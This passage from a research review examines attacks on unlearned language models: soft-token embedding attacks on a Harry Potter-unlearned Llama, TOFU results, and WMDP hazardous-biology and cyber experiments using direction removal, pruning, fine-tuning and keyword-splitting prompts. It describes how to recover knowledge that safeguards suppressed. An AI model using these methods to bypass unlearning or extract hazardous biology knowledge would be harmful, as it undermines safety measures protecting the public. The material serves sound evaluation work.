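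The answers themselves are more persuasive than the percentages. When asked to name Harry's godfather, the unattacked model began to describe *The Cuckoo's Calling* by Robert Galbraith. Galbraith is Rowling's pen name, so even this unrelated answer may be a trace of what the model had learned. Under attack, the model named Sirius Black, and it also produced Hogsmeade as the village near Hogwarts and Aragog as Hagrid's giant spider. None of the attack's targets contained these names, and a model that had retained nothing about the series would be very unlikely to produce them, even in thousands of tries. Some of the output was barely coherent. The model gave the three-headed dog's name as an emoji, with different emojis for the second and third books, before it produced "Fluffy".

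The recovered names show that the knowledge was still accessible after the edit. A model retrained without the novels might know some of the same names, so this result does not show how the edited model compares with a retrained one.

### Why one soft token did better than twenty

Individual attacks recovered answers to 14 questions with one soft token, 12 with five and 11 with twenty. Universal attacks recovered 17, 17 and 14. Each difference is only a few questions, but the last-layer results also fell with more tokens, from 11 to 8 for individual attacks and from 14 to 9 for universal ones.

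Schwinn and colleagues' explanation is overfitting. Twenty soft tokens contain 81,920 adjustable numbers, which leaves plenty of room to overfit to a single opening phrase. A universal soft token has to make 55 different openings likely at once. All of them begin an answer to a question about Harry Potter, so the optimiser is more likely to find a change that puts the model into the state of being about to answer one.

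The held-out questions give this explanation only partial support. When the researchers optimised on a quarter of the questions, the best attack answered 12 of the other 42. When they optimised on half, the best attack answered only 5 of the other 28, although more questions should have reduced overfitting. In the first version of the paper, the researchers suggest that a similar pattern in their safety-training experiments arose because less training data also meant fewer optimisation steps. The drop on the held-out questions could also be due to chance, because with samples this small, both results are compatible with the same underlying rate.

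The 28.6% is also the best of twelve held-out results. With five soft tokens and only the last layer, the attack recovered answers to 4 of 42 questions in one split and 2 of 28 in the other, little better than the unattacked model's 2 of 55. Soft tokens can transfer to questions they were not optimised on, but on this model the transfer depended heavily on using a single token.

### The original model had only one try

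Schwinn and colleagues describe the attacked model's accuracy as close to the original's, 30.9% against 34.5%. By these figures, the attack recovered 17 of the 19 answers that unlearning was supposed to remove, or about 90%, but the two accuracies are not directly comparable. The original model answered each question once, while the attacked model could succeed at any stage of the optimisation and in any of its 32 layers.

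The unlearned and original models were not tested the same way, and the combined attack shows this most clearly. With soft tokens and random sampling together, the unlearned model answered 21 questions, two more than the original. Unlearning cannot have taught it anything about Harry Potter, so the two extra answers must come from the difference in testing. The original would surely have answered more than 19 questions with the same help, but neither version of the paper reports that result.

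A later measure allows a rough estimate. Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Leak@k*, define leakage over $k$ random samples as

$$L_k = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{1\le j\le k} S_j\Big],$$

where $S_j$ scores how well sample $j$ matches the correct answer. If an answer counts simply as right or wrong, this is the expected cumulative success. They summarise its growth with the curve

$$L_k = 1-(1-L_1)\,k^{-\gamma},$$

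in which a larger $\gamma$ means that repeated tries help more. Sampling took the unlearned Harry Potter model from 3.6% on an average try to 27.8% over 100 tries, which gives a $\gamma$ of about 0.063. If the original model's score grew at the same rate, its 34.5% would become 51%, or 28 questions. The attack would then have recovered about 60% of what the original model could produce, instead of 90%. The original may well have a different $\gamma$, and the curve describes random sampling, not optimisation, so the 60% is no more than an illustration of how much the headline comparison depends on the missing number.

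The attack also loses its lead over sampling when both get the same number of tries. With up to 100 outputs from the last layer, the best universal attack answered 14 questions, while 100 random samples answered 15. The attack's small lead in the final paper therefore comes entirely from reading the intermediate layers. Sampling also had an advantage, because Schwinn and colleagues picked the best of five temperatures, the setting that controls how random the samples are. At the other four temperatures, sampling answered between 4 and 13 questions. Two earlier attacks that read intermediate layers without optimising the input answered 4 and 5 questions.

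An example from Reisizadeh and colleagues may explain why random sampling does so well. In it, an unlearned model rarely produces the first token of a sensitive answer but assigns high probability to the rest once that token is in place. Ordinary evaluation takes the most probable token at every step, so it misses the first token and never reaches the rest. If the Harry Potter model works this way, sampling "Sirius" by chance would be enough for it to produce "Black", and the opening phrase of an embedding-space attack may help for much the same reason, by bringing the model to the point where the name comes next.

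### When repeated tries produce lucky guesses

Cumulative scoring can also count guesses as knowledge, as in an example Reisizadeh and colleagues use. A question from MUSE-News, an unlearning benchmark of news articles, asks for the number of the bus route that will replace route 666 to Hel in Poland. The answer is 669. Three unlearned models failed to give it when they chose the most probable token at each step, but all three gave it in at least one of 64 samples. So did a model retrained without the forgotten articles. Unlike "Aragog", a number slightly above 666 is an obvious guess.

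Two of the researchers behind the embedding-space attack later proposed a different way of scoring. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, draw $n$ independent samples, count the number $S_n$ that leak the answer, and compute an upper bound on the probability that the next sample will leak it:

$$M_{\text{bin}} = B(1-\alpha;\; S_n+1,\; n-S_n).$$

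Here $B$ is a quantile of the beta distribution, and the bound holds with probability at least $1-\alpha$. If none of 100 samples leaks, the chance of a leak in the next one is below 3%, at 95% confidence. Extra samples make this bound more precise, whereas they raise a cumulative score. The method would need some adaptation for embedding-space attacks because their successive outputs are not independent.

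### Other ways into the same model

*Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs* (Lynch, Guo and colleagues, 2024) ran eight tests on the same edited model without optimising any soft tokens. Several used Eldan and Russinovich's familiarity score, in which GPT-4 judges whether a completion contains details peculiar to the books. The edited model scored about 0.09, 77% below the original model. Eldan and Russinovich's own figures imply a 98% fall. The difference may be due to a different version of GPT-4 or different settings.

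Prompting raised the edited model's score only moderately. One prompt asked for help because the user's grandmother used to read the Harry Potter books aloud. Others supplied the first lines of the first novel or a summary of the series. With prompts in Spanish and Russian, both the edited and original models did much worse, and the edited one still scored lower. By this measure, the unlearning held up fairly well, and it worked better than simply telling the original model to act as if it had never heard of Harry Potter.

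The results were very different on trivia questions. Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 write 1,239 of them and asked both models for short answers. The edited model did slightly better than the original. When the models only had to choose between two options, most of the original's advantage disappeared. Lynch and colleagues suspect that the familiarity score makes this particular edit look more effective than it was. Eldan and Russinovich trained the model to avoid the books' vocabulary, and a completion without that vocabulary scores low whatever the model knows, but a model can answer "A" or "B" without using it.

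Lynch and colleagues' short-answer result is hard to reconcile with the 2 out of 55 that Schwinn and colleagues measured before their attack. Both teams asked the same model short questions written by GPT-4. The difference could come from the prompt wording or the grading, since Lynch and colleagues had GPT-4 judge the answers and Schwinn and colleagues looked for keywords. If the prompt was responsible, the edited model could already answer many questions under ordinary conditions, and part of the rise from 2 to 17 reflects an unhelpful baseline prompt. The original model's low score on such easy questions also suggests that the prompt was unhelpful. An attack that supplies "Yes, Harry's godfather is none other than" may raise the score partly because it prompts the model better.

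Lynch and colleagues also tested for knowledge inside the network by training linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the correct option from the hidden activations at one layer. On easy questions, the probes were as accurate on the edited model as on the original, and on hard questions the gap was fairly small. In both cases, they were more accurate than the original model's own answers. This suggests that the edit left much of the internal representation alone. However, the wrong options in the easy set were less closely related to Harry Potter, so a probe could often succeed by detecting which option fit the topic rather than which was correct.

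The relearning test came closest to restoring the original score. Fine-tuning the edited model on 8,000 sentences from the first three Harry Potter books, about a tenth of the whole series, brought its familiarity score close to that of the original model. The score draws on all seven books, so the excerpts cannot have supplied everything directly. But they contain many names, and a model that repeats those names in new completions will appear familiar with the series. The original model still scored higher than the edited one after the same fine-tuning.

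The edit also made the model less familiar with four of five related subjects, including English mythology and the production of the Harry Potter films. It seems to have affected a style or region of text more than a list of facts, which would explain how the model could stop sounding like the books and still answer questions about them.

### Attacks that use real words

To and Le (2025), in *Harry Potter is Still Here!*, applied Eldan and Russinovich's method to several base models and attacked them with suffixes made of real tokens. Their optimiser adapts GCG, a search for adversarial strings, and targets a response opening such as "Let's meet a famous wizard! Harry Potter is". A prompt counts as leaking if the response contains at least one correct reference to the series that was not in the prompt. On about 250 prompts, leakage rose from 0 to 8.4% for the edited Llama-2-7B and from 15.5%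 to 53.4% for its 13-billion-parameter counterpart.

These numbers have the same imbalance, because the search checks responses as it goes and stops at the first success, while the "before" figure involves no search. To and Le did not attack the original models, and some unlearned models leaked more under attack than the originals did without one. Llama-3.1-8B leaked on 54.6% of prompts before unlearning and on 67.3% after unlearning and attack. OPT-2.7B, a small model, gave no references before unlearning, but its unlearned version leaked on 5.2% of prompts under attack. The original may have had some knowledge that ordinary prompts did not reach, or an opening about a famous wizard named Harry Potter may be enough to prompt an occasional correct detail.

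To and Le used ICLM-7B, which they say had not trained on the Harry Potter books, as a reference for how well the other models had forgotten. It would also have been a suitable control for the attack, but they did not run the attack on it. They checked their judge more carefully than most. When GPT-4o mini used Eldan and Russinovich's grading prompt, only 28% of the completions it flagged actually showed knowledge of the series, so To and Le wrote a stricter prompt and had a stronger model confirm each success. Using a weaker judge may explain part of that error rate, but the error rate is still a reason for caution about small differences in familiarity.

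### Shared words on TOFU

For the TOFU test, Schwinn and colleagues removed the smallest forget set, two authors with 40 questions, by gradient ascent in one model and gradient difference in another, and attacked both with a neutral target. Without an attack, the two models had ROUGE-1 scores of 0.28 and 0.26. Under attack, all the scores lay between 0.49 and 0.54. Universal soft tokens also worked on held-out questions, with scores from 0.46 to 0.52. (The text of the appendix gives a maximum of 0.41, which its own table contradicts.)

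The score measures matching words, not correct facts, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that the model recovered half the facts. For example, the reference answer for Teodor Alvenmark, the invented novelist from Bergen, might be "Teodor Alvenmark comes from the city of Bergen in Norway." A damaged model that produces "the city the of the" matches three of the ten words and gets a recall of 0.3. If an attack makes the same model fluent again, the model might write "Teodor Alvenmark comes from the city of Lisbon in Portugal." This answer matches eight words and scores 0.8, although both the city and the country are wrong.

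This possibility is worth taking seriously. Gradient ascent is known to damage models, and when To and Le used it on the Harry Potter books, the resulting models assigned ordinary text such low probability that their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was effectively infinite. Forgetting two authors is a much smaller edit and may have done less harm. Even so, the unattacked scores of 0.28 and 0.26 are below the 0.364 that Maini and colleagues measured for Llama-2-7B before it had seen any of the invented authors. They used ROUGE-L, which can never exceed ROUGE-1 recall for the same answer, so the gap is if anything larger than it looks. A model whose answers share fewer words with the reference than those of a model that never saw the material has probably lost some of its ability to write a normal answer. Attacks can also make text more fluent. Schwinn and colleagues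 found in their experiments on safety training that every attacked model's responses had lower perplexity than before.

So the score could rise to about 0.36 without any recovered knowledge. The rest of the rise might come from recovered facts, but it might also come from familiarity with TOFU's way of phrasing answers, which the unlearned model had learned from the other 198 authors and the untouched Llama-2-7B had not. Repeated tries and long responses may also have inflated the score. The attack still left the model far below its accuracy before unlearning, which was 0.985 in Maini and colleagues' tests.

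The number of soft tokens and the choice between individual and universal attacks made almost no difference on TOFU. Both mattered on Harry Potter, where the score depended on a correct name. Overfitting may not have been a problem on TOFU, or it may have occurred without lowering ROUGE-1 much, since a response can get the fact wrong and still match nearly all the words in the reference answer.

A model fine-tuned only on the retained authors would learn the same style without the forgotten facts. Its ROUGE score under the same attack would show how high a score style and repetition can produce without those facts. Neither version of the paper reports this control, so the ROUGE scores are weak evidence that the attack recovered facts about the forgotten authors.

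Better evidence that TOFU facts can survive unlearning comes from sampling rather than embedding-space attacks. Reisizadeh and colleagues used an entailment score, for which a second model judges whether the response implies the correct answer. This score would reject Lisbon. On a one-billion-parameter Llama model, leakage on this score increased with the number of samples for all the earlier unlearning methods they tested. With their own method, leakage stayed near zero for up to 128 samples. However, that method repeatedly samples the model during unlearning and adds the responses that leak most to the forget set. This in effect trains the model on the test, so the result may not carry over to optimised soft tokens.

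### Later tests on pretraining data and TOFU

For the published version of their paper, Schwinn and colleagues added an experiment in which a universal soft prompt doubled Llama-3-8B's word overlap with unseen sentences from the first Harry Potter book, to 0.22. They present this as extraction of training data. The prompt was not optimised on those sentences, but it was optimised on others from the same book. It could therefore have raised the overlap by making the model write short past-tense narrative sentences about Harry, Ron and Hagrid. An overlap of 0.22 is also a long way from reproducing the text. Running the same optimisation on a novel published after the model's training would show how much of the increase comes from style.

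Later work on TOFU has mostly used other attacks. One exception is *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025), which optimised soft tokens towards the answers. These tokens produced the forgotten text even from models that had never learned it. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) compares relearning with prompt-based attacks on models that had forgotten 20 of the authors, and finds relearning substantially more aggressive.

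*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) tests relearning on the same forget set and includes a model trained only on the retained authors. With enough passes over the data, relearning restored the knowledge whichever unlearning method had been used. But the strongest attack fine-tuned the models on the forgotten examples themselves, and fine-tuning on paraphrases or other indirect substitutes recovered far less. The models could therefore have newly learned most of what the strongest attack seemed to recover.

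## What did the attacks recover of hazardous biology and cyber knowledge?

Researchers have recovered all the hazardous biology knowledge that RMU, a well-known unlearning method, had seemed to erase from one model. Łucki and colleagues took a Zephyr-7B model that scored 29.9% on WMDP's biology questions after RMU. They removed one component from its hidden activations at each layer, which raised the score to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning. They changed no weights and gave the model no answers. Evidence from attacks on the embeddings themselves is weaker, because the main benchmark that includes them groups them with fine-tuning in its summary. Most cybersecurity results also show recovery, but they are much less informative because the models had little cybersecurity knowledge to remove.

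WMDP gives more precise numbers than the tests on fiction. With 1,273 biology questions, sampling error is about 2.5 percentage points either way, compared with about 12 for the 55 Harry Potter questions.

### Eleven attacks on 65 models

Che and colleagues started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which answers 70% of the biology questions correctly. They applied eight unlearning methods to it, each with 1,600 passages from biology papers as the forget set and up to 1,600 passages from Wikipedia as the retain set. They saved eight versions of the model at even intervals during each run. They also included a model released by the designers of one of the methods, for a total of 65 models.

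Two of the eight methods, gradient difference and RMU, are familiar from earlier work. A third, RMU+LAT, combines RMU with Sheshadri and colleagues' training against latent perturbations. The other five work as follows:

- Representation noising (RepNoise) makes the activations on hazardous text resemble random noise.
- Erasure of language memory (ELM) trains the model to write like someone who does not know the subject.
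- Representation rerouting (RR) turns the activations on hazardous text at right angles to what they were.
- Tamper attack resistance (TAR) simulates fine-tuning attacks during training and teaches the model to resist them.
- PB&J searches for projections of the activations that hurt performance on the forget set and change little elsewhere.

Che and colleagues rate each model by an unlearning score, which rewards a loss of WMDP accuracy and penalises a loss of general ability. For an original model $M$ and an unlearned model $M'$, it is

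$$S_{\text{unlearn}}(M') = \frac{\big[W(M)-W(M')\big]-\big[U(M)-U(M')\big]}{W(M)-0.25},$$

where $W$ is accuracy on the biology questions and $U$ is a weighted average of three general tests. Half of the weight goes to MT-Bench, which grades long written answers and so picks up damage to the model's fluency. For the best RMU model, $W$ fell from 0.70 to 0.26 and $U$ from about 0.65 to 0.59, which gives (0.44 − 0.06)/0.45, or 0.84. A model that had dropped to guessing on hazardous biology and lost nothing else would score 1.

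Che and colleagues then ran 11 attacks on every model. Five change only the text of the prompt. The other six, which they call tampering attacks, are the embedding perturbation, the latent perturbation, pruning, and three kinds of fine-tuning. The table shows the version of each model with the highest unlearning score.

| Method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
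|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU+LAT | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Che and colleagues also attacked the original model, a comparison that Schwinn and colleagues did not report for Harry Potter. The original model's score rose by at most five points (first row), while seven of the eight unlearned models gained between 31 and 47 points from the best tampering attack. A better prompt or a general boost to test-taking can therefore account for only a small part of the rise.

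The unlearning score is a poor guide to how well unlearning withstands attack. RR has the highest score and ELM the second-highest, yet the attacks brought their models back to 66% and 71%, respectively. The score depends only on answers to ordinary prompts, so a method that only suppresses knowledge can score as high as one that removes it.

TAR is the exception, since no attack raised its model's WMDP score above 36%. But the model is nearly useless, scoring 0.12 on MT-Bench, where Che and colleagues put the baseline for random guessing at 0.1. A model can lose almost all ability to write an answer and still hold hazardous knowledge in its weights. The gradient-difference model scored only 0.13 on MT-Bench, yet fine-tuning restored its WMDP score to 67%.

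### What the embedding and latent attacks can take credit for

The tampering column reports only the best result from six attacks on each model, and fine-tuning was the strongest kind of attack in the benchmark. The column's high scores therefore cannot be credited to embedding-space attacks, but they do set an upper limit on what the embedding and latent perturbations recovered. Either one gained at most 31 points on the RMU model and about 8 on the TAR model.

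The pattern of successes across models gives a better indication. Che and colleagues tabulated how many points each attack gained on each of the 65 models. They gave more weight to models with high unlearning scores, so that the broken ones would not dominate, and ran a principal component analysis, which looks for a few underlying patterns that reproduce most of a table. Three patterns accounted for 89% of the variation. The strongest separated the two attacks that fine-tune on biology papers from the other nine.

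On this measure, embedding and latent perturbations group with the text attacks, and the models on which they succeed are often not the ones where fine-tuning does best. An embedding perturbation therefore behaves more like an unusually strong prompt than like mild retraining, which fits the fact that prompts and perturbations both leave the weights unchanged and can use only what the network already computes. The analysis shows which models the attacks succeed on, but not how much knowledge they recover. The 65 models also come from only eight training runs plus one outside model. Che and colleagues acknowledge that these data points are not independent and treat their p-values as a rough guide.

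On five of the eight unlearning methods, the best of five text attacks gained only one or two points, which is within sampling error. The largest gain was 14 points, on ELM. If embedding attacks produced a similar pattern with somewhat larger gains, they may have missed most of the knowledge that fine-tuning later recovered.

Fine-tuning also took little compute. Che and colleagues counted 600 forward and 600 backward passes through the network for optimising an embedding or latent perturbation, and between 1 and 16 of each for a fine-tuning attack, although the settings in their appendix also list runs of 25 and 50 steps. The better of the two attacks that fine-tune on biology papers did at least as well as the best text attack on 64 of the 65 models.

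Some of these runs used papers from the forget set, which cover the same subjects as the questions, so the model could have learned a few answers from them. The most informative run avoided this problem. Che and colleagues took a single gradient step on 64 passages of harmless biology, and accuracy rose by more than 25 points, or over 300 questions, for six of the eight methods. One step on so few passages about other topics can't have taught the model that many answers, so they must have been in the weights already. The Wikipedia text in the retain set may help explain why one step had such a large effect. It contained little biology, so training did little to preserve ordinary biology during unlearning. The resulting change may have covered the whole subject, and a step on text from biology papers may have undone it.

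### How Łucki and colleagues removed a direction

Che and colleagues used the same attacks on every unlearning method, whereas Łucki and colleagues adapted theirs to each one. They mainly used a latent attack that needs no optimisation. It builds on Arditi and colleagues' finding that refusals in chat models depend on a single direction in the space of hidden activations, and that a model stops refusing when this direction is removed. Łucki and colleagues asked whether unlearning leaves a similar direction behind.

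They first needed text on which the original and unlearned models would behave differently. They had a small version of GPT-4 write about 10,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of papers in the forget set. They ran both models on questions of this kind and recorded the activations after each layer $\ell$. The direction is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

$$r_\ell = \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{unlearned}} - \bar h_\ell^{\,\text{original}},\qquad \hat r_\ell = \frac{r_\ell}{\lVert r_\ell\rVert}.$$

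When the unlearned model then answers a WMDP question, the researcher subtracts whatever part of each activation lies along that direction:

$$h_\ell' = h_\ell - (h_\ell\cdot \hat r_\ell)\,\hat r_\ell.$$

For example, in three dimensions instead of 4,096, removing the direction (0, 0, 1) from an activation of (3, 4, 20) gives (3, 4, 0). The first two numbers stay the same, and the third becomes 0 whatever its value was.

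On the RMU model, this raised accuracy from 29.9% to 64.7%, a full recovery within sampling error. The model's general ability barely changed, with an MMLU score of 57.3% compared with 57.1% before the attack. Removing the directions only at layers 5, 6 and 7, which RMU had edited, was enough for full recovery, and removing the direction at layer 7 alone raised accuracy to 56.7%.

This attack seems unlikely to have put the answers into the model. It uses no target phrase or gradient, and it applies the same subtraction to every question. Each direction is an average over many other questions, so it cannot hold the answers to 1,273 separate ones. However, the attack uses the original model, which can answer the questions, and a little of that knowledge could have carried over in the averages.

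Łucki and colleagues also ran a version of the attack without the original model, which could still answer the hazardous questions. They replaced its activations with the unlearned model's own activations on harmless text, so that the direction separated hazardous from harmless subjects within one model. Accuracy on the RMU model reached 54.6% with MMLU questions as the harmless text and 52.5% with Wikipedia articles. The higher figure recovers about 70% of the accuracy that RMU had removed. General ability fell more than it did with the original model's activations, by about three and a half points on MMLU.

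The result also agrees with earlier work. In 2024, Andy Arditi and Bilal Chughtai attacked RMU by removing one direction throughout the network, and Łucki and colleagues report that this gave 54.2%. Computing a separate direction for each layer accounts for the remaining ten or so percentage points.

### Why one direction can undo RMU

RMU pulls the activation $h$ on hazardous text towards $c\,u$, a multiple of a random direction $u$ of length 1. Write $h_\perp$ for the part of the activation at right angles to $u$. By Pythagoras, the loss splits into two pieces:

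$$\lVert h - c\,u\rVert^2 = (h\cdot u - c)^2 + \lVert h_\perp\rVert^2.$$

The first piece shrinks when the activation gains a large component along $u$. The second shrinks only when the rest of the activation, which contains nearly everything the model has computed about the text, decreases toward zero.

Suppose that an activation starts with length 5 and no component along $u$, and that $c$ is 20, the value Che and colleagues used for their RMU models. The loss is then 400 + 25 = 425. Training can remove 400 of this by adding 20 units of $u$ and leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. Erasing the original content would remove only the other 25, and would probably disturb the activations for ordinary text, which use the same directions. Che and colleagues weighted that kind of disturbance by a factor of 90. A change along a random direction like $u$ disturbs ordinary text much less,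 because those activations presumably make little use of it.

Adding $u$ is still enough to ruin the model's answers, because later layers rescale each activation to a standard size. In the example, the activation now has a length of about 20.6, so rescaling reduces the original content to roughly a quarter of its usual strength, alongside a large, meaningless signal. If only the component along $u$ has changed, the difference between the two models' average activations points exactly along $u$. The attacker can compute this difference without knowing which direction the designers drew, and subtracting it restores the content to full strength.

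If RMU had reduced its loss on hazardous text to zero, every hazardous passage would produce the same activation, $c\,u$, and removing $u$ would leave nothing behind. Łucki and colleagues got 56.7% from layer 7 alone, so their model was far from this point. Its activations still carried most of the information needed to answer the questions, in directions that RMU had not changed. Training RMU for longer or changing the balance between its two losses might remove more of this information, probably with more damage to the rest of the model.

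Łucki and colleagues then used the same direction to find text prompts that anyone could type. They found that particular keywords triggered the noise that RMU adds, so they measured how closely each token's activation after layer 7 aligned with the direction, broke up the triggering words with spaces or stray characters, and repeated this until no token's alignment exceeded a threshold. One question was about what might happen if a virulence factor passed from one microbe to another. The RMU model answered the original wording with nonsense fragments, but with the key words broken up, it chose the correct option and then wrote sensible questions about cell division.

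Inserting characters at regular intervals, without looking at the activations, did not significantly change the WMDP score. The latent test therefore exposed a weakness in this model that ordinary prompts could exploit. A separate search for an adversarial text prefix targeting the same weakness reached 53.9%.

### Harder cases: NPO and refusal training

Łucki and colleagues ran the same tests on two other versions of Zephyr-7B. They trained one with NPO, using the correct answers to the hazardous questions as the outputs to avoid and adding a loss on the retain set. They trained the other to refuse, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of safety training that teaches a model to favour one response over another, in this case a refusal over the correct answer. DPO is not meant to remove knowledge, so this version shows how well an attack works on a model trained only to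 behave differently.

| Test on biology questions | RMU | NPO | DPO (refusal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8% | 38.6% | 48.2% |
| Direction removal | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |
| Pruning | 54.0% | 40.4% | 50.4% |
| Fine-tuning, 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| Fine-tuning, 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |

RMU did worse than refusal training in every row except the logit lens. If unlearning changed the model more deeply than safety training does, RMU should have done better. Łucki and colleagues conclude that existing unlearning methods mostly hide hazardous knowledge, much as refusal training does. The results for RMU support a harsher conclusion, since its edit was easier to reverse than refusal training.

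Łucki and colleagues scored individual weights by their importance for hazardous text and for general ability, then set to zero those that mattered only for hazardous text. Pruning 0.9% of the RMU model's weights this way raised accuracy by 24 points. Setting a weight to zero cannot store a fact about virology, so the deleted weights must have been blocking knowledge that the rest of the network still held.

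NPO resisted the attacks best. Removing directions brought its model back to only 45.1%, and removing the direction at a single layer reached 38% at most, so NPO's changes are spread across the network. RMU edited three layers and left one strong direction that carried through to the later layers. Łucki and colleagues see signs of "deep unlearning" in NPO, though they note that it damaged general ability more.

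Several results cast doubt on whether NPO removed much. Direction removal lowered the NPO model's MMLU score from 52.1% to 45.6%, so the attack damaged the model, and the 45.1% accuracy may understate what the weights contained. Accuracy reached 49.4% when the researchers computed the directions from Wikipedia text and the unlearned model alone, which was higher than when they used the original model as well. Ten examples of harmless biology raised accuracy to 52.7%, and a thousand restored the full original score, as they did for RMU and DPO.

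Fine-tuning on ten examples of general biology gives clearer evidence that the hazardous knowledge was still in the model than fine-tuning on a thousand, because a thousand texts could contain a few of the answers to WMDP's questions. The RMU model answered about 400 more questions correctly after seeing ten passages three times each, and ten passages are too few to have supplied that many answers. For NPO and DPO, Łucki and colleagues turned the harmless texts into multiple-choice questions before fine-tuning, so part of the gain may come from relearning how to answer such questions.

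### When reading the activations finds nothing

The logit lens gave a very different impression of RMU. Łucki and colleagues used it to read an answer from A to D after each layer. In the original Zephyr-7B, correct answers became readable at layer 19, and the best layer scored 66.2%. In the RMU model no layer did better than 31.8%, which is close to guessing. (For the DPO model, the running text of the paper gives 56% where its summary table has 48.2%. It is the easiest to read on either figure.)

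The same weights gave 64.7% once the researchers subtracted a direction at each layer, so everything needed to form the correct answers was still present. A tester who had used only the logit lens would have concluded that RMU had removed the answers from the whole network. The logit lens shows only what the network computes, and by layer 7 the added signal had already disrupted the computation, so the correct answers never formed in the later layers. Reading activations can reveal an answer that the model computes but does not output, but it will miss knowledge that an early disturbance prevents the model from using.

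Results also depended on whether questions were placed inside the chat template, which normally marks where the user's message begins and ends. Łucki and colleagues found adversarial text that produced scores of 51.4% with the template and 31.2% without it, or the reverse. They also tried a variant of direction removal that takes the direction from a principal component analysis. With this variant, the RMU model scored 53.7% with the template and 34.1% without it. Suppression can also depend on the template. An early DPO model, trained only with the template, scored 28.7% with it and 46.8% without it. A tester who tries only one format could therefore report that an attack failed, or that an edit succeeded, when simply adding or removing the template would have reversed the result.

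### What a recovered score says about hazardous capability

Some of the adversarial prefixes that Łucki and colleagues found restored most of the RMU model's accuracy on WMDP, a multiple-choice benchmark, but not its ability to hold a conversation. Others restored fluent conversation, but the answers were often wrong and overconfident. Multiple-choice accuracy is enough to show that knowledge remained in the weights, but not to judge risk, because a model that picks the right answers may still be unable to help with anything dangerous.

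Che and colleagues checked this more directly by running their models on a second, unrelated evaluation of dual-use biology from the UK AI Security Institute. Accuracy on the two tests had a correlation of 0.64, so WMDP accuracy explains only about 40% of the variation in the other score. They then tested whether a model's vulnerability to tampering on WMDP predicted the rest of that variation. For every attack except pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text, it predicted very little. Tampering tests may therefore reveal a good deal about how a model would do on the same questions under new attacks, but little about how it would do on different ones.

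Each team also tested a single open model of seven or eight billion parameters. Their results show that common unlearning methods can leave hazardous biology knowledge in such a model. A larger model knows more and may store it differently, so the same edits could have different effects.

### Why the cybersecurity evidence is weaker

Before unlearning, Zephyr-7B scored lower on cybersecurity than on biology, answering 42.6% of WMDP's cybersecurity questions correctly. Łucki and colleagues measured 27.7% after RMU, 32.7% after NPO and 33.5% after DPO. Unlearning therefore lowered its cybersecurity accuracy by 9 to 15 points, compared with about 35 in biology.

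RMU's results in cybersecurity still resemble those in biology. Direction removal brought accuracy back to 41.6%, pruning to 41.8%, and fine-tuning on five forget-set examples to 41.7%. Direction removal regained about 93% of the lost accuracy, but this share is uncertain by about 15 percentage points either way, compared with about 8 in biology, because the sampling error on 1,987 questions is about 2.2 points either way and there were only 15 points to recover. Because the three attacks agree so closely, a chance result is unlikely, and it is reasonable to conclude that RMU suppressed cybersecurity knowledge as well.

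NPO appears to have either erased the cybersecurity knowledge completely or left most of it in place, depending on the attack. Removing directions at every layer damaged the model generally, lowering its cybersecurity score to 23.4% and its MMLU score to 25.6%, roughly chance level on both. When the researchers removed only one direction, at layer 15, the cybersecurity score came to 35.0%, a gain of about two points that sampling error could explain. Pruning gained less than half a point. Fine-tuning on five forget-set examples raised the score to 40.0%, which would recover about three quarters of the points lost to unlearning.

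A low cybersecurity score may not mean that a model has lost cybersecurity knowledge. Łucki and colleagues also tested their biology models on the cybersecurity questions. The DPO model trained to refuse questions on hazardous biology scored 33.5%, and the one trained to refuse cybersecurity questions scored 33.7%. With NPO, the biology model lost 5.7 points on cybersecurity and the cybersecurity model lost 10.4, so more than half of the apparent unlearning also occurred in a model that wasn't trained to forget cybersecurity. The biology training may have damaged the model generally, or it may have created a tendency to avoid correct answers to anything that looks hazardous. In either case, an attack that raises the score may only be repairing that damage or removing that tendency.

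The cybersecurity forget set is also poor. Łucki and colleagues describe its texts as mostly pages scraped from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and often of doubtful quality. The biology texts, by contrast, are scientific papers. An edit aimed at such a loose collection of pages may miss much of the knowledge the questions test, which would help explain why the scores fell so little.

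Surveys of the field give no reason to expect unlearning to work better for cybersecurity knowledge. In *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) treat unlearning as a security measure and ask how thorough it must be against different attackers. They put knowledge of attack techniques in the same class as knowledge of biological agents. They argue that only "true forgetting", their name for the retraining standard, would be an adequate defence, because a determined attacker may have full access to the weights. They judge that no method they reviewed achieves it.

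The WMDP experiments can't support that judgement because they have no retrained model for comparison. For cybersecurity, a more practical improvement would be to repeat the attacks on a model that scores well above 42.6% before unlearning. If there were 40 points to remove instead of 10 or 15, a partial recovery would be clearly distinguishable from sampling error, and general damage would account for a smaller share of the drop.

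## Could the attack have supplied the answers itself?

The attack could have supplied the answers if the tester optimised the soft tokens towards them. Such an attack makes a model print facts about TOFU's invented authors even if the model has never read about them, so the output is not evidence that knowledge survived unlearning. This objection is much weaker against attacks that did not use the answers researchers scored them on, and those attacks provide the best evidence on Harry Potter and hazardous biology.

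### Forcing answers out of a model that never had them

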